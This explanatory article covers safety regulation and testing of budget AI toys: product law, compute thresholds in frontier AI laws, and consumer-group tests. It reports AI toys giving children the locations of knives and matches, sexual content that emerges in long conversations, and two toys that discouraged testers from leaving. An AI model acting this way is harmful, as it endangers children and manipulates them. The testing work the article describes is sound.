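# Safety assurance for cheap, mass-market AI products

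## Budget AI devices and how a product is cleared for sale

A budget AI device is a low-priced consumer product, sold in volume, whose behaviour depends partly on an AI model. Talking toys are the best-known kind, and others include robot vacuum cleaners, home cameras, voice-controlled desk lamps and small household robots. Safety assurance means showing that such a product is acceptably safe, both before it goes on sale and for as long as people use it. For most of these devices, ordinary product safety law, which also covers kettles and pushchairs, governs this work. The newer laws on very powerful AI models mostly do not apply.

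China's industry ministry estimated the country's AI toy market at about 24.6 billion yuan (roughly $3.4 billion) in 2024 and expected it to reach 29 billion yuan in 2025, according to *实地调研｜深圳，把算力塞进AI玩具里* (吴, 2026), a field report from Shenzhen for the business magazine *Caijing*.

### From a child's question to a toy's reply

A plush toy that sells for just under 100 yuan (about $14) contains a microphone, a speaker, a battery, a circuit board, a control chip five millimetres square and a wireless module the size of a thumbnail. When a child asks about the weather, the chip and the module send the recorded sound over the 4G phone network to a data centre, where software turns the speech into text. A large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to generate text, then composes an answer, which is sent back and played through the toy's speaker. According to 吴, the whole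 process takes about one second.

Curio, an American maker of plush AI toys, describes a similar route that also includes a phone app and the company's own servers. The parent pairs the toy with the app over Bluetooth. The toy then sends encrypted audio over the home Wi-Fi to Curio's servers, which process it before a language model produces the reply. In the app, a parent can read or delete transcripts of the conversations, or add a standing instruction, such as to talk more about dinosaurs. Curio deletes transcripts after 90 days. The maker's server is important for safety because it lets the company add instructions, filter replies or replace the model without changing the toy.

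The model usually receives more than the child's latest sentence. In ToyTalk, the research system behind *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), every request includes the twelve most recent messages and a running summary of the earlier conversation. This lets a toy appear to remember, but it also means that a child's earlier words go out again with each new question.

Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015, also sent a child's voice to a server, but software there only picked the best match from thousands of lines that writers had prepared, according to *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) for the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. Someone could have read every line before the doll went on sale, but testers can only sample the replies of a toy that composes each one afresh. When Murray and colleagues asked the same AI toy the same question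 twice, they did not always get the same answer.

### Where the model runs

The chip inside a cheap toy has far too little memory to run a large language model. Espressif's *Introduction to LLM Solution*, a chip maker's guide for companies that build such products, lists the working memory of its low-cost C3 chip as 400 kilobytes. Even a language model that is small by current standards, with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), needs about 1.5 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, well over 3,000 times as much. The chip therefore collects sound, cleans it up a little and recognises a wake word, while the language processing happens in the cloud. Espressif's chips can also run a compact vision model that detects objects on the device itself, which suits products such as cameras.

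Some developers run the language model on the device itself, using a stronger processor. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a children's companion toy that works entirely offline. Only small models with compressed parameters fit, and the developers had to limit how much text the model could take in at once to keep replies quick. Their system did better than the same kind of small model without a memory, but in some areas it did less well than systems with larger models. The appeal of working offline is avoiding the cloud, which most social robots depend on. *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (2026) lists the cloud's drawbacks as cost, delay and privacy. But an offline toy that gives dangerous answers is harder to correct, because its maker has to get new software onto every unit.

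A third design, described in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), splits each response between two models. A tiny model on the device writes the first four to eight words, and a cloud model continues from there. The device shows the opening words immediately and cannot retract them, so any safety filter in the cloud runs too late to block them.

Cheap toys often use powerful models. The teddy bear Kumma, from the Chinese company FoloToy, cost $99 and ran by default on GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model when it came out in 2024. Toy makers pay to use such a model by the token (a word or a fragment of one), so the toy's price has little to do with the model's size. A model that runs on a server can also be small; ToyTalk's had three billion parameters.

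Renting a model adds little to the cost of making a toy. 吴 found toy makers paying about 20 yuan per toy for a licence to a Baidu model designed for role-play, and calculated that this buys more than 40 million tokens, or 400,000 exchanges at 100 tokens each. The estimate of 100 tokens looks low. 闻 (2026), in the Shenzhen newspaper report *一场大会催生4000万元订单 这家深企把AI大模型装进小玩具*, gives daily totals of 120 billion tokens and nine million dialogues for one platform that connects toys to models. If a dialogue there means a single exchange, each one uses about 13,000 tokens, presumably because instructions and conversation history are sent with every question. At that rate, 20 yuan would cover some 3,000 exchanges, or fifty a day for two months. Even that may be enough, since most toys in this price range are used heavily for less than two months.

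Buyers often cannot find out which AI model a product uses. Murray and colleagues could not establish which models Curio used. They found OpenAI and Perplexity AI named only in the fine print of Curio's privacy terms, as companies that might receive a child's data. In January 2026, more than 100 organisations, researchers and parents complained about the same lack of transparency in an open letter to toy makers, summarised in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* (2026).

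### The companies behind one toy

Six or more companies may help make and sell a single AI toy bear. A **model provider** such as OpenAI, Baidu or ByteDance runs the language model. A **module supplier** sells the wireless part, often with the provider's software already installed. A **contract manufacturer** assembles the toy for another company, and a **brand** puts its name on the box. An **importer** brings the toy into the country, and parents may find it on an **online marketplace**. One company can fill several of these roles, and a small brand may understand little of what the others have supplied.

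Lierda, which sells 4G modules for AI toys at under 14 yuan each, has made it easy for companies to enter the market. It shipped about 500,000 of the modules in 2025. One of its managers told 吴 that a customer could have a prototype in one day, samples in five and mass production in fifteen. That timetable leaves little time to study how a toy behaves with children.

闻's report describes a company in Shantou, a centre of Chinese toy-making, that for years produced remote-control cars and promotional giveaways for foreign brands. It now sells a talking study companion under its own name, with sales of more than 500,000 in less than six months. The conversational software came from an outside platform, Xiaozhi AI, which links general models such as DeepSeek and Doubao to the products of nearly 150 manufacturers and connected over 1.5 million devices in seven months. A mistake or a repair in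 a shared layer like this could reach dozens of brands at once.

The model provider, unlike the others, can disable a product's AI after the product has been sold. A conventional parts supplier cannot do this with a component in a toy that a child already has. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended FoloToy after testers published Kumma's replies, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported. Providers have been much less careful about granting access. When PIRG later tried signing up as a developer, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to do with its models.

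### How product safety law works

Most product safety systems share a basic plan, which the European Union's version shows clearly. Legislators set fairly general requirements, and technical committees write standards that spell out how to meet them. A harmonised standard is a European standard written to match a particular legal requirement. If a manufacturer follows one, authorities presume that the product meets that requirement. The European Union's *Conformity assessment* guide stresses that such standards are voluntary. A manufacturer may choose another technical solution, but must then explain it in more detail.

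The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the requirements before it is sold. For many products the manufacturer may do this alone, which is called self-assessment, or internal production control in EU law. Other products, typically riskier ones such as medical devices, require third-party assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. In both cases the manufacturer analyses the risks and compiles a technical file. According to the European Union's *Preparing technical documentation* guide, the file must contain the risk analysis and demonstrate compliance with all applicable EU rules.

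The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the letters CE on the product. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement, though shoppers could easily mistake it for official approval. According to the European Union's *CE marking* guide, no central EU body grants permission to use the mark, and the manufacturer pays for the assessment. If a notified body took part, its four-digit number appears beside the letters.

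Public authorities mostly check products after they go on sale, through market surveillance. They can demand the technical file, which the manufacturer must keep for at least ten years. If they find that a product is unsafe, they can order its withdrawal, which stops further sales, or a recall, which also gets it back from buyers.

The brand is mainly responsible under this system. A company that has a toy made elsewhere and sells it under its own name counts as the manufacturer and is responsible for the whole product, including "any components or systems supplied by others". On a plain reading, that includes a rented language model, which the brand can test but not inspect internally. Importers have a narrower duty to make sure, before sale, that the manufacturer has done the assessment, compiled the file and applied the marking.

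The main difficulty with AI devices is that the CE mark refers to the product as it was when it went on the market. A kettle changes little after that, but an AI device's model can be replaced. Kumma's owners could choose a different model through a web page, and any maker with a server can change the model overnight. Under the EU guide, manufacturers should review the declaration when the product changes, but they may not be responsible for a product that someone else has altered. The guide does not settle which case applies when a model provider updates a model that thousands of toys already use.

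### Product safety and frontier regulation

Frontier regulation is aimed at the most capable AI models and their developers. Its rules usually take effect above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation beyond which a law presumes that a model needs extra scrutiny. These regulators worry about very large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer networks. A toy assessor checks the narrower matter of whether a product is safe when people use it in foreseeable ways, including when a toddler chews it.

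Kumma shows how much the two examinations can miss. Suppose OpenAI had tested GPT-4o thoroughly and found no serious danger of mass harm, and a laboratory had checked the bear for loose eyes and flammable stuffing and found nothing wrong. Both findings could be correct, and a parent would still not know how the bear answers a four-year-old who asks about matches. To find out, somebody has to test the model and the toy together, with the maker's instructions and filters in place, and neither examination inherently includes that test.

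### Four kinds of harm

**Harmful content** means words or images that are dangerous or unsuitable for the person who receives them. When asked where to find knives in the house, Kumma suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and advised the child to ask an adult. This kind of harm comes from the model and its filters, so a company can often correct it on the server.

**Psychological and developmental harm** can occur without any single harmful sentence. The worry is that months of conversation with an agreeable machine could harm a child's attachments and social growth. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates children's media, lists attachment among the serious risks of AI toys in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Two of the toys that Murray and colleagues tested sometimes discouraged them from leaving when they said they had to go. A short laboratory test can detect that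 behaviour but cannot measure its effect on a child over a year.

**Loss of privacy or security** covers recordings that reach the wrong people and devices that strangers can control. MediaLaws' *Playing by the Rules* recounts that Germany banned the doll My Friend Cayla in 2017 because its microphone could transmit conversations without people nearby being properly aware of it.

**Physical injury** is the traditional subject of product safety law, and an AI toy can cause choking or burns just as any other toy can. The new element is the actuator, a part that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor, wheel, lock or heater. Espressif's guide recommends small servo motors for turning a toy's head and larger motors for driving wheels. When software that depends on an AI model controls such parts, an error in the model's output can make them move incorrectly.

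The categories overlap, and a legal outcome can depend on where one draws the line. Suppose a child burns a hand after a toy explains how to strike a match. The injury is physical, but it resulted from what the toy said. MediaLaws quotes a description of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's powers that leaves out mental and emotional harm, as well as physical harm not directly caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation. Under that description, the agency could act on a burn from the toy's battery but very probably not on the burn from the match.

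## What training-compute thresholds measure and leave out

Frontier AI regulation usually starts from the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). This is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate the total before training and confirm it afterwards from its own records, without anyone having to judge how the model behaves. But the total does not depend on where the model is used, so it is the same whether the model goes into a bank's fraud department or a stuffed toy.

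### The triggers now in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) poses systemic risk (roughly, harm that could spread across the whole EU market). The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). A developer may contest the presumption. The Commission may also put a model below the threshold in the same class, partly because of how many people use it.

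The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Training compute above this level indicates that a model able to generate language, images or video counts as general-purpose, but it is not a strict cut-off. Developers of general-purpose models mainly have to provide documents: a technical description, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

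California's SB 53 applies to general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. The total includes any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

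New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures. Its amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California allows 15 days. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

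California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. New York's takes effect a year later, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Law | Compute trigger | Revenue test | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | None | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | None | August 2025 |
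| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $500 million, for the heavier duties | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | $500 million, for the heavier duties | January 2027 |

### A small model's share of the threshold

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

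Take a model with three billion parameters, the size that the ToyTalk researchers ran on a server for their talking toy, and suppose that its developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is 1.8% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 0.18% of the American threshold. To reach even the EU's 10^25 operations, the developer would have to train the same model on about 556 trillion tokens. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that speed, training the small model would take roughly 950 chips for a week, and training a model at the American threshold would take about 530,000. Real training runs are slower and would need more chips, but the ratio stays the same.

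The small model slightly exceeds the EU's lower training-compute threshold, so its developer would probably have to produce the documents the Commission requires, none of which covers how the model responds to children.

Some models in budget devices would fall outside these laws however much compute developers used to train them. SB 53 covers only foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A robot vacuum's detector for cables and socks has one narrow job, so it would not count as a frontier model even if its training took more than 10^26 operations.

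### Falling training costs

A fixed threshold covers fewer capable models over time if developers learn to get the same results from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The small model's 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP is about one fifty-sixth of the EU's upper threshold of 10^25, a gap that would take roughly two years and three months to close at that rate. A capability that now requires 10^25 FLOP could therefore appear in a model trained with as little compute as the small one by early 2029. For a capability that now requires 10^26 FLOP, it would take about three and a half years.

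Small models may well improve more slowly than this. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Some innovations even make small runs worse. If much of the sixfold gain comes from techniques like these, the developer of a toy's model will gain far less from them.

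The estimate also covers computation but not memory, which is scarce on a cheap device. A developer could use the same 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model ten times larger on a tenth of the text. That model might be better, but it would not fit in a toy's memory.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so the small model benefits from computation that the formula leaves out. The AI Act's introductory text counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but California's definition does not mention it. An earlier version of New York's bill would have covered any model distilled from a frontier model with more than $5 million worth of computation, which might have included some fairly small models. The amended law has no such clause.

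The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP has started to miss models at the top of the market. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

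If Anthropic has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations, it counts as a frontier developer in California. But the duty to publish a report applies only to each frontier model, and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations doesn't qualify, however capable it may be. That same model would have used nine times the compute of the EU's upper threshold, 10^25 operations. So the problem is at least partly where California and New York set their thresholds, and legislators could lower them while still using compute as the measure.

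### Small models with high scores

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) provides the best evidence on small models. Puri, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, collected results for more than 5,000 open language models from a public leaderboard. Each model's score was its average on six tests of skills such as mathematics, following instructions and answering graduate-level science questions. For a given score and date, Puri calculated the 25th-percentile size of all the models that had beaten that score. By this measure, the size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Scores of 30% to 50% showed the same downward trend, and the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%.

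Puri then studied what a person could do with such models by breaking historical cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images into steps and measuring the computing power each step needs. A single high-end desktop chip could handle most of the campaigns. Ten older data-centre chips, which anyone could buy second-hand for a few thousand dollars, could handle all of them.

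Puri acknowledges several limits to these results. Developers may tune models for well-known tests, so a high score does not guarantee a useful model. The simulation shows that a criminal could afford to run models of up to 30 billion parameters, but it does not show that models of this size are good enough for every campaign.

Puri measured the number of parameters in models, whereas the legal thresholds are based on training compute. A developer who cuts a model to a tenth of its size and trains it on ten times as much text uses the same amount of compute. Smaller models are easier to hide and cheaper to run, but the tenfold reduction in size does not by itself mean that dangerous models are falling below the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

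### Dangerous models and dangerous uses

Puri worries that small models may soon help criminals do things that once required a large model, and that laws covering only large models will miss them. California's legislature had a similar concern and wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and could require further legislation.

This worry is often confused with a separate argument, that harm depends on who uses a model, for what and in what physical form. The same answer from a model may be harmless to an engineer but dangerous to a four-year-old. A navigation error matters much more in a robot at the top of a staircase than in one on a flat floor. Knowing how many operations went into training doesn't help in either case.

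The two concerns call for different remedies. If small models are becoming dangerous, governments might lower the compute threshold, watch for misuse or restrict what developers may release, but these measures would not make a talking toy bear safer. A model that writes convincing phishing emails is a threat on any laptop, and putting it in a toy adds very little to the danger. Lowering California's threshold to 10^23 operations to protect children would subject many ordinary models to rules about weapons and cyberattacks without requiring anyone to test the bear.

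The two concerns may overlap in persuasion. Puri cites an experiment in which open models with as few as seven billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. A toy that coaxes a child to keep playing relies on a related ability, and a model small enough to run cheaply may already have it. That is only a guess, since an experiment on political persuasion provides little evidence about small children.

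The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has long urged governments to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. The firm has invested in model developers, including OpenAI and Mistral, and would benefit if lawmakers agreed. Its argument is still reasonable for toys, where how a model is used matters more than its size. The argument is much weaker as a case against rules for frontier models. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a rule against that use may come too late, and the people most likely to misuse the model are the least likely to obey the rule.

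### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler offer the fullest defence of compute thresholds, though they call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous and some trained with a great deal could be harmless. They argue that a threshold should be an initial filter, a cheap way to pick out the few models that deserve a closer and more expensive look.

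Training compute has several advantages as the basis for a threshold. On average, models trained with more compute are more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if they are misused or fail. Developers can calculate the figure at little cost before a model exists, which they can't do with a test of its behaviour. Outsiders such as data-centre operators can help to check it. Evading the threshold is hard because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it will generally end up with a weaker model. Since compute costs money, the burden falls mainly on companies that can afford it.

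Heim and Koessler argue that once a model exceeds a training-compute threshold, regulators should find out more about it and the developer should put serious effort into studying its risks. The safeguards required should then depend on evaluations of the model. They add that in a complete system of AI law, most requirements should not depend on training compute. Other regulation would have to address the risks of smaller models.

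The American laws fit this description fairly well. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than the bill the governor vetoed earlier, and aimed at the most powerful and expensive models. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law is supposed to generate evidence about frontier risks that legislators can use later. New York's act states that its duties apply in addition to those in other laws. Neither law seems to have been meant to settle the safety of toys.

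It is unfair to criticise a compute threshold for missing a dangerous teddy bear, which it was not designed to catch, as long as other rules cover toys. Heim and Koessler describe what a complete legal system should contain, but a parent buying a toy today needs those other rules to exist already and to work.

The defence has a weakness even when thresholds are used only to detect large-scale risk. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because later stages typically added about 1% to total compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. But later stages can affect capability far more than those percentages suggest. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their main training runs, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own capabilities index. California's decision to count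 reinforcement learning now seems sensible.

Even with those operations in the total, some record-setting models stay under 10^26. Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk, and they told regulators to update their thresholds. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions. The state has also announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

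### A toy that rents a regulated model

Cheap toys often run on rented large models, so frontier regulation can apply to the models they use. If a $99 bear runs on a model that a company with billions in revenue trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, SB 53 covers that model. Selling the toy company access to the model counts as deploying it, because the law's definition includes making a model available for combination with other software.

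The developer must assess catastrophic risk, which in both states means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping human control. A toy bear that tells a child how to strike a match falls far short of this definition. The law also excludes risks from information that is readily available elsewhere, and instructions for lighting a match are.

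The result would be the same if the bear upset 100,000 children in their own bedrooms, because those would be 100,000 small incidents. A faulty software update is harder to classify. If one update made the motors in a popular home robot behave wildly, and 60 people were badly hurt on the same night, that could well count as a single incident with more than 50 victims. But it would still have to involve one of the listed kinds of conduct, and an ordinary malfunction probably does not.

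Developers must also report any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no 50-person minimum. This requirement might apply to a robot whose model evaded its operator's control, but probably not to a toy that simply gives a bad answer.

The brand has no duties under SB 53 because it has not trained a frontier model. Even a toy company with more than $500 million in revenue would be outside the law, because the revenue test applies only to developers who have crossed the compute threshold.

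The developer's published report could help a parent a little, because it must list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. If the developer bars products for small children, that restriction should appear in the report. But the parent would first have to know which model the bear uses, and toy makers often do not disclose this.

### Other triggers

Several other triggers could replace compute or work alongside it. Most would do little for a budget device.

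Capability tests measure what a finished model can do, so they indicate danger more directly than a count of training operations. Heim and Koessler agree, but note that the tests are much harder to carry out and come too late to serve as an early filter. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic prefers to combine tests of a model's final capabilities and its ability to escape monitoring with a measure of how much AI contributes to building new AI. Outside evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. This may well be a better way to find dangerous frontier models, but the bear's three-billion-parameter model would pass easily because its capabilities are too limited to raise concern. In a toy, a weak model can be the worse choice if it is more likely to misinterpret what a child says or stop following its instructions.

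**Revenue and spending tests** exempt small companies, and most makers of budget devices are small by the standards of these laws. A brand would have to sell about five million $99 bears in a year to take in $500 million. At $14 a toy, it would have to sell about 36 million, and its revenue would equal roughly 15% of China's AI toy market in 2024. A Michigan bill uses spending instead of compute. It covers an organisation after a year in which it spent $100 million or more, provided that one of its models cost $5 million or more, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A brand that pays 20 yuan per toy to rent a model would spend about $2.8 million on a million toys. Such tests make sense for keeping costs off start-ups, but they are close to useless as a guide to which toys are safe, because a small brand may well have done less testing than a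 large one.

**The number of users** is a more promising measure. Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with training compute to catch the most widely used models. For budget devices, it might work better alone. A shared platform such as Xiaozhi AI could exceed a user threshold even if none of the brands on it did. But nobody knows the number of users before a product goes on sale, so a user threshold wouldn't protect the first children to use a toy.

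Use-based rules fit these products best. A legislature could require tests for any toy that converses with children, or any household product in which a model controls a heater or a motor, whatever the model's size. The EU's high-risk category takes roughly this approach. Such a rule would apply equally to a teddy bear connected to a rented frontier model and to an offline bear running a small one. But regulators would have to enforce it across a very large number of products and sellers, many of them abroad, whereas a compute threshold applies to only a few companies.

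California's own review may favour the existing kind of test, which is based on compute and revenue. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the definitions the department must review and the factors it must weigh. These factors include whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute and revenue satisfy all of these much better than capability tests, which do badly. Use-based rules would fit awkwardly in a law about model developers.

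A use-based rule would leave the brand responsible for a model that it did not build and cannot inspect. The most useful frontier provision for a toy maker may therefore be the EU requirement that developers of general-purpose models give information to the companies that build on them. A brand could use this information to learn what a model does badly before children use it. However, the EU waives this requirement for models released under free and open-source licences, unless they pose systemic risk. Many of the small models that could run inside an offline toy have such a licence.

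## Tests of what AI toys say to children

Most public evidence about how AI toys answer children comes from consumer groups, whose testers buy a handful of toys, talk to them and write down the replies. University researchers have tested language models with hundreds of written questions that a child might ask. The consumer groups have found serious failures in some toys. A clean result is much weaker evidence than a bad one, because a few hours of conversation cover very little of what thousands of children will say.

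### Four toys in 2025

For PIRG's 2025 report, Murray and colleagues bought four toys: Kumma; Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket from Curio (unrelated to xAI's model of that name); Miko 3, a $199 wheeled robot; and Robot MINI, a $97 plastic robot. They could not fully test Robot MINI because it kept losing its internet connection. Kumma had no age setting, but Grok and Miko 3 let a parent enter the child's age, and the testers reported many of the results for those two toys with the age set to 5.

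The testers asked about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. Grok refused most of these questions but suggested looking in a kitchen drawer for plastic bags. Miko 3 named likely places to find bags and matches. Kumma, running on GPT-4o, told the testers where to look for knives, pills, matches and bags. When they switched Kumma to a model from the French company Mistral, it also explained in four steps how to strike a match, while warning that matches were for grown-ups.

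In short conversations about sex, drugs and violence, all three toys tended to change the subject or refer the user to an adult, though Kumma often gave some information first. The testers then held conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, in which Grok kept to its limits but Kumma did not. After talking about the cartoon *Peppa Pig* and ideas for a date, a tester mentioned the word "kink", and Kumma explained it, listed several kinds and asked which sounded most fun. In other long conversations, it raised sexual role play that the tester had not mentioned.

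Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. But the bear supplied much of the new sexual material itself, so persistent questioning doesn't fully explain the result.

Miko 3 was harder to coax into saying unsuitable things, partly because it had such a poor memory. One tester told it that his favourite colour was blue, immediately asked it what his favourite colour was, and got no answer. In its usual mode, the robot treated each question as the start of a new conversation. Such a toy is duller to play with, but nobody can steer it gradually towards a forbidden subject.

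Some faults had little to do with the language model. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and began talking about the game. When a tester wanted to go and play with friends, the robot started a nursery-rhyme video. The parents' app recorded 19 minutes of use in a week when the testers used the robot for more than an hour.

Murray and colleagues call the replies they published a sample. The results show what these toys can say, but not how often they say it.

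### What the 27% figure measures

For *AI Toys*, a January 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, testers tried Miko 3, Curio's Grem and a toy called Bondu, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. They judged 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children. These included material about self-harm and drugs, risky advice, unsafe role play and failures to set proper boundaries.

The rate depends heavily on what the testers ask, so a child will not necessarily hear something unsuitable in more than a quarter of the toy's replies. Repeated questions about drugs will produce a worse figure than questions about dinosaurs. In the same assessment, many toys handled simple requests, such as telling a joke, adequately when the voice recognition worked.

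Scoring more replies also gives a more precise estimate of how often a toy responds inappropriately. If testers judged 27 of 100 replies inappropriate, the true rate for questions of that kind could be anywhere from about 19% to 36%, at 95% confidence. If they judged 270 of 1,000 inappropriate, the range would narrow to about 24% to 30%.

The assessment also found that when testers mentioned being hurt, scared or in danger, some replies sensibly suggested telling an adult, but others treated the situation as a game or refused to engage. "Real-time" alerts about risky content reached parents late, and parents' transcripts left out some words without explanation. A parent who relied on these controls could easily miss the most important conversations.

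Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for children aged 5 and under. Its test accounts started at age 6, so this advice rests mainly on concerns about attachment and lost play rather than on what the toys said. Curio welcomed the group's work and said that deploying AI for children carries "a heightened responsibility", according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). The makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not respond to the magazine.

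### Seven toys in 2026

PIRG published more tests in December 2025, this time including the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a plastic toy marketed for children as young as 3. A conversation with the bunny that began with *Peppa Pig* and *The Lion King* moved to sexual subjects within about twenty minutes. Alilo said it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review".

The bunny failed again a year later in PIRG's 2026 report on seven toys, which Daily Voice described in *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The bunny and a $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs both gave sexually explicit answers. The bunny also told testers where to find batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags, while the panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversations went on.

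Other toys had improved. Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Miko 3 was less likely than before to protest when a tester wanted to stop, and that parents could now disable its chatbot entirely. Miko told Giella that its robot outscores leading general-purpose models on the company's internal child-safety benchmarks. Parents can't judge that claim well without seeing the questions and the scoring.

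In 2026, a robotic pet from Ropet unexpectedly took photographs of a researcher, including while it was in Minor Mode, a setting that the company claims prevents new photos. Testing the pet's language model would not reveal this failure of a safety control.

Amazon, Walmart and Macy's quickly removed the toys that PIRG had flagged, Belsky (2026) reported on 21 November in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. Two days later, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found over 50 such toys on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499. Many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 but gave its age range as 16 to 18.

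Amazon then removed toys from at least eight brands, according to the campaign group Fairplay, and said sellers of AI toys must get prior approval. The brands included GoLabs and Alilo, whose toys had failed PIRG's tests, but also Miko, whose robot had improved in them. The tests also helped build support for temporary bans in California and New York.

### The Kumma case

PIRG published its first findings about Kumma on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy the next day for violating its policies, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The terms of the suspension remained private. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear. Moneywise reported that FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN the company was conducting an internal safety audit.

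FoloToy changed its Kumma bear after the audit, according to The National (2025). By the time PIRG published its December tests, Kumma was back on sale and no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks. Its safeguards also worked in longer test conversations in 2026.

OpenAI acted before any regulator did. It did not have to prove that the toy broke a safety law, trace the buyers or recall any bears. Market surveillance authorities normally cannot move that fast. The toy also improved, although the public record does not show how much of this was due to the suspension, the bad publicity, the audit or a change of model.

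The case gives less reason to think that a provider's terms of use can assure the safety of toys in general. OpenAI's policies already required companies to "keep minors safe" and banned exposing them to sexual content. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it gives developers tools to detect harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Yet it suspended FoloToy only after a consumer group had published the bear's replies. Its monitoring had either missed the problem or not yet led to a suspension.

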